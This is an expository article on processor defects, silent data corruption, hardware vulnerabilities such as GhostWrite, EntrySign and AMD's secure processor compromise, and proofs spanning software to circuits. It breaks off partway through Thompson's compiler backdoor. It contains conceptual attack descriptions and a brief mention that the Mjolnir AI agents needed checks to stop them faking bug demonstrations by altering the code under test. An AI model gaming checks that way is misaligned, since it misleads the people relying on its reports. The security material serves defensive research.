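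The machine responsible had clean error logs, and the failure came and went. Engineers eventually ran the job as a single thread, and found that one core, number 59, gave the same wrong answers every time. These are some of its results, rounded down to whole numbers:

| Calculation | Correct result | Result on core 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1³ | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 26,854 | 32,809 |

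To find the faulty instruction, the engineers had to reduce 430,000 lines of assembly code to 60 lines that still produced the error.

No proof about Facebook's program, the compiler or the processor's design could have caught this error, because the fault was in one core and not in the design. Suppose Facebook had proved that its program decompresses every file that isn't empty. The proof would have been about a model in which the integer part of 1.1⁵³ is 156, so it would have succeeded. A verified compiler would have translated the program correctly, and a proof about the processor's RTL would have succeeded too.

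A proof might have helped, but only if its fault model allowed one core to return wrong results any number of times. Calculating each size twice on core 59 would have given 0 both times, so to satisfy such a theorem, the program would need a check that doesn't depend on that core, such as repeating the calculation on another machine. The check would catch the error when the program runs, and the proof would show that the check is sufficient.

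### How many chips are defective?

Across hundreds of thousands of machines, Dixit and colleagues found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported a similar problem at Google in *Cores that don't count* and called the affected cores "mercurial". Neither group gave exact figures.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report testing more than a million processors at Alibaba over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the chips' manufacturer. The manufacturer confirmed every faulty processor they reported. Google published its own estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), based on further tests of chips it had replaced.

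| Study | Company | Share that silently corrupts data |
|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | Meta | hundreds of processors in hundreds of thousands of machines |
| Hochschild and colleagues | Google | a few cores per several thousand machines |
| Wang and colleagues | Alibaba | 361 processors per million |
| Mitra and colleagues | Google | about 1,000 chips per million |

Defect rates vary more between chip models than between companies. Alibaba's rates ranged from 8 to 929 per million across nine processor designs, and Google's from 318 to 1,857 across 11 platforms. Newer chips were no better in either study. All these figures are probably too low, because a chip counts as defective only if a test or user has detected the fault.

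Alibaba's and Google's figures for when defective chips are found are hard to compare because they count different things. Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors before they went into production, but this figure leaves out any faults its test programs missed. For one Google platform, testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines, while crashes and other suspicious events led engineers to 49%. Google also counted machines whose chips caused crashes without corrupting data. Mitra and colleagues estimate that manufacturing tests miss about 5,000 defective chips per million in total, at least ten times the industry's target.

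### Why "one chip in a thousand" is not an error rate

Google's estimate of 1,000 per million means that one chip in a thousand is defective. It does not mean that one calculation in a thousand is wrong, or that every chip makes an occasional mistake. Mitra and colleagues measured the error rate separately, by running tests on processors already known to corrupt data. The median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, so a typical defective chip gave one wrong output in

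> 1,000,000,000 / 820,000 ≈ 1,220 hours, or about 51 days

The other 999 chips produced no errors from this cause. The average over all thousand chips is 820 errors per billion hours, although no single chip has that error rate. The average is about seven times the 114 per billion hours that IBM once set as its target for silent errors in its Power4 systems, according to Dixit and colleagues.

Error rates also vary widely around the median. At Alibaba, some combinations of processor and test program produced one error every 100 minutes, while others produced hundreds per minute. Someone with a single computer will probably never encounter this problem, but someone whose processor is defective may encounter it repeatedly.

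The share matters more for a job that needs thousands of chips at once. Take a job on 16,384 GPUs, roughly the scale at which Meta trained one of its language models, and suppose that one in a thousand is defective. Then

> expected number of defective GPUs = 16,384 × 0.001 ≈ 16
>
> chance that none is defective = 0.999¹⁶³⁸⁴ ≈ 1 in 13 million

The second line assumes that defects are independent from chip to chip, which is doubtful for chips of the same model from the same factory. If the whole job ran on chips as good as Alibaba's best design, with 8 defects per million, the chance of having none would be 87%. The first line holds without independence, but only if the share of defective chips is right for the chips in question. Google's share also covers a chip's whole lifetime, and operators remove defective chips when they find them, so a job on well-tested GPUs should start with fewer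 than 16.

Mitra and colleagues also measured a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours for defective machine-learning chips. At that rate, 16 such chips would give a wrong output about every three days. Companies have observed similar rates. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Meta that a training run on 16,000 GPUs had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, and that silent corruption in GPUs caused 1.4% of the failures, or one every eight days. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 confirmed incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, which would be one every five days on 16,384 GPUs. Incidents include only what engineers or their tools noticed, so wrong outputs should be more common than incidents.

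### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's language-model training. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. The loss, a measure of the model's errors, jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two, which led the engineers to suspect silent corruption. In several later runs the loss jumped again, but at different points. This supported the suspicion, because a software bug would normally cause a jump at the same point each time.

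When the researchers replayed the work that had exposed each defect, the defective GPUs' failure rates ranged from every replay to about one in 100 million. The standard stress tests missed more than 60% of these GPUs. Error-correcting memory, temperature sensors and the GPUs' error reports showed nothing unusual.

Only a quarter of the defects appeared in testing before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year after deployment. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the cause is wear. Late discovery alone is weak evidence for this, since a defect present from the start may go unnoticed until a program triggers it. But they also report that a GPU's error rate usually rises once errors begin, which is stronger evidence of wear. Google attributes its late failures mostly to manufacturing defects that develop early in a chip's life. The two companies run different chips under different loads,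 so both may be right.

### The same instruction, right and then wrong

ITHICA is a tool that Vavelidou and colleagues built to turn ordinary programs into hardware tests. When the program calculates a result, the tool adds a second copy of the instruction and compares the two:

> r₀ = a × b
>
> r₁ = a × b
>
> report an error if r₀ ≠ r₁

Repeating a computation on a defective chip can expose an error if the chip doesn't make the same mistake twice. Vavelidou and colleagues argue that most defects that escape factory tests don't produce the same error every time, because an instruction's result can depend on what the processor did just before, the contents of its internal buffers, and its voltage and temperature. Factory tests easily find a multiplier that is always wrong for certain numbers, but they can miss one that is wrong only in rare circumstances, which may change from one instruction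 to the next.

The researchers tried this on more than 3,000 Google servers. They added ITHICA's checks to Google's own test programs, which already checked their final outputs:

| Servers detected by | Number |
|---|---|
| both kinds of check | 58 |
| ITHICA's checks only | 31 |
| the programs' own checks only | 6 |

ITHICA detected 89 defective servers, 39% more than the 64 detected by the programs' own checks. Adding ITHICA's checks to other Google programs exposed 11 more. Google had already set aside all 3,000 servers because of suspicious behaviour, so these numbers can't be used to estimate the defect rate across its fleet. In 24% of the errors ITHICA caught on a closely studied group of servers, both copies of the instruction produced wrong results, but the results differed.

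These results challenge several conclusions of earlier studies. Wang and colleagues had found that tests which exposed a defective instruction used it far more often than other tests did. But Vavelidou and colleagues found that for 13 of the 22 servers that only one program had exposed as faulty, another program used the failing instruction more often. Earlier researchers had also used short tests to identify faulty instructions, but when Vavelidou and colleagues ran the failing instructions in isolation for 100 hours with the original inputs, only one of the 14 servers they studied most closely failed again.

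The type of instruction that produces an error may not show which part of a chip is broken. Of 46 servers with errors in vector instructions, which operate on several numbers at once, 31 also made errors in other kinds of instructions, so the fault may not be confined to the vector unit.

There is good evidence that heavy use and particular inputs alone don't explain when errors occur, though they may still have an effect. This is consistent with Alibaba's finding that some processors fail only when hot, since temperature also varies.

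Floating-point and vector instructions caused 92.9% of the errors. This is mildly reassuring for operating-system kernels, which mostly compare whole numbers and read and write memory. However, four of the 14 closely studied servers also had errors reading or writing memory, and a single wrong comparison can make a kernel grant access it should refuse.

### What the defences miss

The cheapest defence is to screen chips with test programs and remove those that fail. But 560 of Alibaba's 633 test programs detected no faults in tens of thousands of processors, and it is hard to predict which programs will be useful. One processor failed a certain test only above 59 °C, well within its normal range, after passing days of tests at lower temperatures. Another failed a test only if a different test had warmed it up first. Google set aside 20 confirmed defective servers for the ITHICA study, and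 six showed no errors in any of the study's tests.

ByteDance therefore tests suspect GPUs with the training job that went wrong. Zheng and colleagues' system has two groups of GPUs process identical data and compares short fingerprints of their results. Once it has found the group that differs, it repeats the work in more detail to find the faulty GPU. This requires software that gives bit-for-bit identical results every time. The test also starts only after someone has noticed a problem, and by then the job may have saved corrupted data.

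Duplicating instructions can catch an error as it happens, but not if the error is the same both times, as on core 59. ITHICA also can't duplicate instructions with side effects, and it doesn't check kernel code. Checking every arithmetic instruction made programs take 2.2 times as long on average. Because a defective chip keeps making errors, a data centre can run the checks only some of the time and still expect to find the chip eventually, though some wrong results will get through before then.

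In a lockstep processor, two cores execute the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. This detects errors even if one core is always wrong. Wang and colleagues consider it too expensive for all but a few critical applications, because it uses two cores to do the work of one. It also relies on the two cores not sharing a fault. In about half of the faulty processors that Alibaba studied in detail, the defect affected every core. The cores often failed at very different rates, so a comparison would still catch many errors, but it would miss an error if both cores read the same wrong value from a shared cache.

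Error-correcting codes and ordinary checksums protect data that is already correct. If a processor calculates 5 instead of 6 and then computes a checksum, the checksum will match the 5. The processor can also miscalculate the checksum. One faulty processor at Alibaba made a service report 26 cases of invalid data in four and a half hours, although the data was fine.

For matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the work in training a language model, there is a checksum that tests the calculation itself. Let **1** be a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row. Then

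> (A × B) × **1** = A × (B × **1**)

The right-hand side takes much less computation than A × B. Suppose the first row of A is (1, 2) and the rows of B are (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first row of the product is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. On the right-hand side, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 is also 41. If a faulty GPU returned (19, 23), the sum would be 42 and the check would fail. If it returned (18, 23), the two errors would cancel and the check would pass.

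Rounding is a bigger problem than cancellation. Language-model training often uses number formats with only two or three significant digits, so the two sides of the check differ slightly even on a healthy GPU. A check strict enough to catch small errors therefore gives constant false alarms. Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, reduces the rounding error by using the higher precision in which GPUs add up products internally. If the sums still look suspicious, it repeats the multiplication when a GPU is idle and compares the results bit by bit. AEGIS also compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice. It slowed training by 0.86%. After its introduction, other methods found only one further case of silent corruption, though those methods miss many cases.

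An end-to-end check tests only the final result of a computation. For example, a program might decompress a file it has just compressed and compare it with the original. Such a check should run on a different machine. Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* quotes Hochschild on a Google core that encrypted data so that "only it could decrypt what it had wrongly encrypted". Encrypting and decrypting data on that core would have returned the original data, so the check would have missed the error.

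### Could a faulty chip accept a bad proof?

Proof assistants run on these same processors, so a defective chip could in principle cause them to accept a flawed proof. For this to happen, somebody would have to submit a flawed proof, and the chip would have to make an error at the step that should have been rejected, turning the rejection into an acceptance without disturbing anything else. An error elsewhere would be more likely to crash the checker or make it reject a correct proof, and people would notice that.

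Running the checker again on a different machine removes nearly all of the remaining risk. If one machine in a thousand is defective and defects are independent, both machines are defective in one case in a million. Even then, a flawed step would go undetected only if both machines accepted it. Using processors from different makers makes independence more plausible and guards against design bugs shared by every chip of one model.

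Running the computation again on the same machine is weaker evidence, because a defective chip can repeat an error exactly, as Core 59 did. Mitra and colleagues argue that this seldom happens, because the chip's internal state changes between runs, and ITHICA's results support their argument.

The second machine also has to do all the work itself. If it loads results that the first machine saved, it may load the error too. Both machines may also make the same error if they run a copy of the checker that a defective machine miscompiled. Even a complete second run will not expose a bug in the checker's source code.

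A second check is especially worthwhile after an automated search. If a program submits millions of flawed proofs, there are millions of chances for a chip defect to cause one to be accepted, and the search stops at the first accepted proof. Only that proof needs rechecking, which usually takes little computation compared with the search.

Rechecking protects a proof from processor errors more easily than it protects the verified program. A proof is a fixed text, so anyone can recheck it years later on as many machines as they like. But a kernel computes once, on one processor, whether to grant a request, and may act on a wrong result before anyone can repeat the calculation.

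## What can go wrong in processor designs, microcode and firmware?

Repeating a calculation on a second machine can expose a defective chip, but not a design error if both machines have the same model of processor. In October 1994 a number theorist, Professor Nicely, noticed that his Pentium computer gave a wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. The result was wrong on three different Pentium computers but right on his older computers.

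### The Pentium division bug

*Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the Pentium's division fault to a lookup table on the chip. The Pentium worked out a quotient digit by digit, as in long division, and took each digit from the table. Digits could be negative, so a later digit could correct one that was slightly too large. In decimal, for example, dividing 87 by 3 could start with 3 tens instead of 2. Since 3 × 30 is 90, which is 3 too many, the next digit is −1, and the quotient is 30 − 1 = 29.

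The Pentium used base 4, with digits from −2 to 2. Five of the table's 2,048 entries contained 0 when they should have contained 2. Later digits can't make up for an error that large, because even if all of them are 2, together they add only

> 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

Intel said that a faulty script had left out the five entries. The 2024 analysis, which reconstructed the table from the chip's transistors, found that a mathematical mistake in the table's definition had left out 16 entries. The absence of the other 11 had no effect.

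About one in 9 billion values triggered the error, so random testing could easily have missed it. But Intel's own tests had found it in May 1994, and the company had quietly corrected the design. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

A proof covers all input values at once. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), of Intel, say the company has concentrated on formally verifying arithmetic since this bug. Its main technique is symbolic simulation, which runs a simulated circuit on variables instead of particular bits. A circuit with two one-bit inputs, a and b, produces a formula in a and b. If the formula matches the specification, the circuit is right for all four possible inputs. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe making symbolic simulation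 the main check on the part of the Core i7 that executes its internal instructions, and dropping coverage-driven testing of that part altogether.

### An instruction that bypasses memory protection

A processor that does arithmetic correctly can still fail to protect memory. In August 2024 the German research centre CISPA announced a flaw called GhostWrite in the C910, a RISC-V processor from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025) explain in *RISCover* that some of the chip's instructions for storing vectors treat the address they receive as a physical address instead of translating it through the page tables. An ordinary program can therefore write any byte anywhere in physical memory, including the kernel's memory and the registers of attached devices. The related C920 has the same flaw. The researchers gained full control of Linux in less than a second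 in every attempt on three C910 boards.

GhostWrite would void seL4's integrity theorem, whose proof relies on an invariant about page tables and on the assumption that a program can write to memory only through them. Rowhammer breaks the invariant by changing a page-table entry, while GhostWrite breaks the assumption even when every entry is intact. Because that assumption is about the hardware, a kernel can't protect itself by managing its page tables more carefully. seL4's other theorems fail as well, because a program that can overwrite the kernel's code can make it do anything, and one that can rewrite page tables can read any secret.

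The only known remedy is to disable the chip's vector extension, which Linux has done since version 6.14. This makes the assumption true again, but Michely (2024), in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*, notes that it also makes core functions of the processor unusable. A kernel that had never enabled the vector unit would not have been exposed.

RISCover, the tool that found the flaw, runs short random instruction sequences on several processors and reports any processor whose results differ from the majority's. It needs neither source code nor a model of the correct behaviour. On three other chips, the T-Head C906 and C908 and the SpacemiT X60, it found instructions that let an ordinary program halt the whole processor. A halted processor changes no data, so integrity is preserved, but seL4's proofs would not guarantee availability.

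### How a processor recognises its own updates

Intel and AMD can repair some design errors in chips they have already sold because many of their instructions run on microcode, which breaks a complex instruction into simpler operations that the circuits can carry out. Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues point out in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* that manufacturers can use it to patch processors in place without special hardware. Intel introduced such updates in 1995, the year after the Pentium bug. Thomas and colleagues observe that RISC-V chips still have bugs despite their simplicity, and that this simplicity prevents repairs of this kind.

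Updates also mean that an instruction's behaviour can change after somebody has written the hardware model. The processor must therefore accept patches only from its manufacturer. On AMD's Zen processors, which the company has sold since 2017, the check works roughly like this:

1. AMD computes a hash of the patch, a short number that depends on its whole contents, and signs the hash with a private key.
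2. The patch comes with this signature and the matching public key.
3. The processor hashes the public key and compares the result with the hash of AMD's real key.
4. It hashes the patch and uses the public key to check the signature.

AMD's check of microcode signatures depends on nobody being able to find a second key or patch with the same hash. The EntrySign flaw made it possible to find one. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google researchers who discovered the flaw, who explain that AMD had used CMAC as its hash function. CMAC is meant for two parties who share a secret key, and it gives no protection against someone who knows that key.

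A toy version starts with a total of 0. For each number in the message, it adds the number to the total, multiplies the result by the secret key, 7, and keeps the last two digits.

| Message | Total after the first number | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 9 | 28 | 59 |
| 5, 2 | 35 | 59 |

In the first message, the total just before the last multiplication is 28 + 9 = 37. Anyone who knows the key can start a different message with 5, which makes the total 35, and then add 2 to reach 37 again. Both messages must then give the same final result.

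Every processor needs the key to check patches, so an attacker only has to extract it from one chip. AMD made the attack even easier by using an example key published by the US standards agency NIST and keeping it from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4. The Google researchers forged public keys and patches that the processors accepted.

An attacker needs administrator privileges to load a patch, according to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025). They can then change what instructions do, and could, for instance, make an instruction that should return a random number return the same number every time. The chip would then no longer match the hardware model.

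A verified kernel does not give ordinary programs the privilege to load microcode, so EntrySign alone would not let a malicious program escape from seL4. The vulnerability matters if someone loads a bad patch before the kernel starts, and it matters to cloud customers who rely on the processor to protect their data from the server's administrator.

AMD replaced the hash function and updated the processor's security firmware so that the new check is in place before anyone can load a forged patch. Google's first advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2025), listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected, and Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) adds Zen 5. Installing the fix has been slow. Ubuntu explains that the complete fix has to come from each computer's manufacturer as an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. Without that update, a computer can't load AMD's newer microcode. Updated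 versions of Linux instead load the last compatible release, from October 2025, so these computers also miss AMD's later microcode fixes.

### Firmware beneath and beside the kernel

Some boot firmware keeps running after it starts the operating system. On RISC-V, the kernel runs in supervisor mode while the firmware stays in machine mode, which has full control of the hardware. The firmware may emulate operations that the processor does not carry out itself.

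The firmware on the BeagleV Fire, a small computer with a SiFive processor, emulated misaligned stores, which are writes to an address that isn't a multiple of the value's size. Thomas and colleagues found that when a program stored a zero this way, the firmware sometimes wrote −1. A program could trigger the bug without special privileges or an attacker's involvement. The latest firmware fixes it.

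In the notation of the memory axiom, the program wrote v = 0 to address a, and the new memory had m′(a) = −1. Since −1 is stored as all ones, every bit of the stored value was wrong. Kernels usually align their own data, so this error is more dangerous to ordinary programs. A proof about the program or about the processor's circuits would not have exposed it, because the error was in software that was part of neither.

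On x86 processors, firmware can also run in system management mode (SMM). The processor interrupts the kernel, runs the firmware with greater privileges than the kernel has, and then resumes the kernel where it left off. *Sockeye* (Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues, 2025) cites Sinkclose, a flaw in AMD's hardware that allowed a kernel to run arbitrary code in this mode. AMD warned in its bulletin on EntrySign that malicious microcode could also compromise SMM, again only if the attacker was already an administrator. The BIOS update for EntrySign fixes this too.

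Management engines are small, separate processors on the same chip. The AMD Secure Processor, for instance, is an Arm core that starts before the main x86 cores, initialises the hardware and keeps running its own firmware. In SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting a customer's virtual machine from the server's operator, it also signs the statements that customers use to check which firmware versions are running.

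Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, took over this processor on Milan, the first generation of AMD's server chips with SEV-SNP. They needed administrator control of the server and the ability to rewrite the flash chip that holds the firmware, but they did not have to open the machine. They exploited a flaw in how the boot ROM, the first code to run, decrypts firmware. AMD had mentioned the flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. The boot ROM cannot be changed after manufacture.

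AMD had designed its signing keys to limit the damage from old firmware. Somewhat simplified, each version v has its own secret seed s(v), and each seed is a hash H of the next one:

> s(254) = H(s(255)), s(253) = H(s(254)), and so on down to s(0)

The function H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Firmware version 3 receives the seed s(3), so an attacker who breaks that version can compute the seeds for versions 0 to 2 but not the seed for version 4. A customer who insists on version 4 is therefore safe from that attacker.

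The scheme fails if an attacker learns the root seed, s(255), because every other seed can be computed from it. AMD had prevented firmware from reading the fuses that store the root seed but had not properly prevented it from writing to them. Shen and Qin showed that this write access was enough to recover the seed. They could then sign a statement that the server was running any firmware version they chose, including fully updated ones.

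AMD recommends restoring the official firmware image to the flash chip. This removes malicious firmware, but it doesn't help customers if the attacker operates the server. AMD replied that the theft of the root seed needed no separate action because it depended on the flaw already disclosed. The theft did depend on that flaw, but the key scheme was supposed to protect customers even after an attacker had broken an old version.

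Even people who don't use SEV-SNP could receive a server with altered firmware that starts normally. seL4's theorem assumes that the kernel is already loaded and in the right initial state, and the owner of such a server would have no good reason to believe that assumption holds.

### Checking a platform against its manual

Many of these failures concern how a computer's parts are connected and configured, which instruction-set specifications don't cover. Shen and Qin mention another example, the Fabricked attack, which bypasses SEV-SNP by changing how AMD's chips route memory traffic during startup.

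Manufacturers rarely publish the RTL that would settle such questions, but they do publish manuals, often thousands of pages long. Fiedler and colleagues created Sockeye, a language for turning the relevant parts of a manual into a formal model. It also describes how software sets up the hardware and what security property should hold. An SMT solver then searches for a violation of that property.

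One of their models describes the ThunderX-1, a server processor with Arm's TrustZone, which divides software into a Secure world and a Non-Secure world. A controller on the chip decides which regions of memory each world may access. The researchers used a solver to check whether Non-Secure software could change Secure memory in two steps. The solver found that it could, by changing the controller's settings to give itself access and then writing to the memory. Tests on hardware confirmed that the settings were writable. Marvell, which now sells the chip, said its current OCTEON processors had the same problem, and it issued a fix.

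When the researchers changed the model so that only Secure software could alter the settings, the solver found no attack in two steps. To rule out longer attacks, they used an invariant:

> Every region is unused, restricted to the Secure world, or does not overlap Secure memory.

The solver checked that this condition holds after the initial setup, that no single step can break it, and that Secure memory stays unchanged while it holds. Together, these checks cover any number of steps, as the invariant in seL4's integrity proof does.

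Fiedler and colleagues modelled eight platforms and completed four proofs covering three of them. They also found two critical errors in the manuals. They note that the isolation guarantee of Arm's confidential-computing architecture, Arm's counterpart to SEV-SNP, can be stated in the same form. The proofs apply only to the sections of a manual that somebody has transcribed, and a chip that departs from its manual can still be insecure. But a chip's buyers can do this work without the manufacturer's help, and each proof rules out a whole class of errors, whereas a search for bugs can always miss one.

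### AI agents and open roots of trust

A root of trust is a small chip, or part of a larger one, whose code runs first. Its ROM verifies the signature on the next stage of firmware, which verifies the stage after that, and so on. The root of trust also holds the keys the machine uses to prove to others what it is running. Examples include Caliptra, an open design for data-centre chips, and OpenTitan, which is in some Chromebooks.

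In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search such projects for bugs. General-purpose tools often look for crashes, but the worst errors in a root of trust may not cause any. Caliptra's firmware, for example, accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privileges. This could let a caller use direct memory access to reach forbidden memory without causing a crash.

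Correct code can also look like a mistake. OpenTitan stores "true" and "false" as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4 to guard against bit flips. The two numbers differ in eight bits, so a single flip can't turn one into the other.

Mjolnir gives its agents a short description of each project's threats and conventions. One agent examines each file, others remove duplicates and challenge the findings, and another tries to demonstrate each remaining bug in the project's own tests. An automatic check and a final review are meant to stop agents from producing false demonstrations by altering the code under test.

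To measure how much the system misses, MacDonald and colleagues ran it on a March 2026 release of Caliptra's core firmware, in which developers had since fixed 34 security-relevant bugs. All the fixes came after the training data of the two Google models they used. They compared Mjolnir with the best of four simpler setups, each a single agent running the same model:

| Known bugs | Total | Mjolnir, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Single agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mjolnir, Gemini 4 Argon | Single agent, Gemini 4 Argon |
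|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a public security advisory | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Other security fixes | 22 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Extra hardening | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 12 |

The stronger model found half the bugs, including every one serious enough for an advisory. With Flash, the agents that read the code found 18 bugs, but the reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight of them. Each setup ran only once, so the small differences may be partly due to chance. In a separate test, five Flash runs on the same code reported 25 different issues, and 16 of them appeared in only one run.

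Maintainers also confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings as previously unknown bugs, including five in the RTL of an OpenTitan chip. There were fewer than 64 distinct bugs, because 37 of the findings came from repeated scans of the same firmware. When several maintainers judged the same findings, their verdicts matched only about half the time, mainly because one gave less weight to a missing safeguard if an attacker could not exploit its absence alone.

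The search is useful, especially before manufacture, when developers can still fix the ROM. A typical run on Caliptra's runtime firmware cost $180 with Flash and $31 with Argon, far less than a permanent flaw would cost. But the search does not replace a proof. Many of the bugs that both models missed violated external standards or rules about what must stay locked after a reset. Someone could state those rules as theorems, and an attempt to prove them would fail wherever the firmware broke them.

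### Open and secret designs

Researchers outside the company can examine Caliptra in this way because its source is public, but they can't do the same for Intel's microcode. *CustomProcessingUnit* (2023) notes that manufacturers keep the details confidential, which prevents independent audits. Secrecy also kept people from understanding the flaw in AMD's boot ROM sooner. A little over four years passed between AMD's brief notice and the first working attack, during which customers had little basis for judging how serious the flaw was. When AMD published part of its secure processor's firmware in 2023, the researcher Dohrmann soon found several flaws in it.

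Manufacturers can verify a secret design themselves, as Intel does with its arithmetic units, and this protects customers from many errors. But nobody outside Intel can check what the proofs assume or which parts of the processor they cover. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to join a software proof to a hardware proof.

Publication helps attackers too, particularly when a flaw is in a ROM that nobody can patch. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details of their new findings for this reason. But secrecy did not stop Shen and Qin from reconstructing AMD's firmware, or Google from recovering the key behind EntrySign. The case for open designs is stronger, because secrecy slows defenders at least as much as attackers and rules out independent proofs.

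RISC-V is an open instruction set that anyone may build a chip for, but most of the fast RISC-V chips on sale have secret designs. Even published source may not match the chip. T-Head released RTL for the C910, but it lacks the vector unit that contains GhostWrite. Even a complete and flawless proof about that RTL would have applied to a different circuit from the one in customers' machines. Thomas and colleagues ran Cascade, a leading RTL testing tool, on T-Head's published designs for 14 days without finding the flaw. RISCover found it within the first second of testing the chips themselves.

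## How far down have proofs been carried in a single system?

A kernel proof assumes that the processor follows its documented instruction set, and a processor proof can show exactly that about a circuit. Someone who has both can try to join them:

The program meets its specification on any machine that follows the instruction set I. The circuit follows I, so the program meets its specification on the circuit.

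The circuit proof turns the software proof's assumption into a theorem, but it relies on further assumptions about gates and memory chips. A proof can replace an assumption in the same way between any two neighbouring layers, such as a source language and an instruction set.

The step is valid only if I means the same thing in both proofs. Suppose a compiler's proof relies on a model that allows loads from odd addresses, while the circuit's theorem covers only even ones. Both theorems are true, and tests might never expose the difference, but nobody can complete the joint proof without changing the compiler or the circuit. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) recommend joint proofs in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* because developers of adjacent layers often introduce bugs by making subtly different assumptions.

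Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, found a worse problem when they joined a processor to the compiler for CakeML, a dialect of the functional programming language ML. The compiler's main correctness theorem had a long list of assumptions about the machine, and the part about pointer alignment contradicted itself. The theorem was therefore true but applied to no machine, since none could satisfy its assumptions. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody noticed it until someone had to prove the assumptions for a particular machine.

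### One program, from its specification to the circuit

Lööw and colleagues' simplest example is wc, a program that counts the words in an input such as "to be or not to be".

1. The specification is a function in the proof assistant HOL. It splits the text at the spaces and takes the length of the resulting list, which is 6.
2. A translator turns such functions into a CakeML program and proves that the program finishes with the specified output.
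3. The compiler translates the program into machine code for Silver, a processor that the researchers designed for this project. By the compiler's theorem, this code behaves like the program if the machine follows Silver's instruction set.
4. The program needs system calls to read the text and write the answer. There is no operating system, so the researchers wrote the calls in machine code and proved them correct for the same instruction set.
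5. The processor is a circuit in Verilog, a widely used language for writing RTL. The researchers proved that it follows the instruction set.

Silver's LoadConstant instruction shows what the last step involves. It puts a number in a register and adds 4 to the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. In the instruction set, both changes happen in a single step. The circuit needs several clock cycles, because it has to wait for memory to deliver the instruction. The theorem therefore matches steps of different lengths:

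> For every number k there is a number m such that the circuit after m clock cycles has the same registers and memory as the instruction set after k instructions.

The instruction set no longer appears in the combined theorem for wc. If the input is at most about 5 MB and the memory starts with the right contents, the circuit eventually halts permanently. Its output is the number of words, or possibly only the beginning of that answer if the program ran out of memory.

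CakeML programs ran some checks when they started, and the compiler's theorem treated a failed check as running out of memory, which it allowed. The first programs on Silver failed these checks because the researchers had the memory layout and startup code slightly wrong. The theorem still held, much as CompCert's theorem would hold for a compiler that rejected every program. In the new version, a program that fails a check uses a valid default configuration instead of stopping.

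### Three stacks, from 1989 to 2019

Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI) published the first well-known verified stack in 1989. CLI used the Nqthm theorem prover to verify a processor and two compilers for it, one for a Pascal-like language and one for a Lisp-based language. The top-level specification was the meaning of programs in these languages. In a later version of the stack, the lowest proved layer was a description of the FM9001 processor in CLI's own hardware language, and LSI Logic manufactured a chip from a translation of that description. Lööw and colleagues quote Moore, one of the stack's main architects, as calling the languages "too simple to be of practical use". The languages had no input or output, and the compilers could not run on the processor they compiled for.

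The Verisoft project built its stack in the 2000s using the proof assistant Isabelle. Its processor, VAMP, had a pipeline that worked on several instructions at once and could execute them out of order. The proof ended at a description of the circuit inside the proof assistant, which an unverified tool translated into Verilog. The source language, C0, resembled a subset of C. The team verified about 1,500 lines of the compiler's code generator but not its parsing, input or output. They also had no verified way to translate the compiler itself into machine code for VAMP.

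Silver is a much simpler processor than VAMP, but its proof reaches Verilog, and the programs above it are more realistic. They include a sorting program, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler. To run them, the researchers put Silver on an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can configure after manufacture. Users of this stack still have to trust the following:

- The formal account of Verilog has to agree with Vivado, the commercial tool that turns Verilog into a configuration for the FPGA. The researchers kept to a small part of the language whose meaning is uncontroversial.
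- The code that prints the circuit as text has to be right, as CompCert's printer does.
- Vivado, the FPGA and the memory chips have to work correctly.
- An Arm core on the same board runs Linux and a Python script, which load the memory and handle the output.

The Arm core was used for convenience, and a simpler set-up could omit it. Earlier CakeML proofs assumed much more, including a correct operating system and x86 or Arm chips that match their formal models.

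### Thompson's attack on compilers

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a way to hide a back door where no reader of source code can find it:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiles itself.
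3. The attacker compiles this version, installs the binary and restores the original source.

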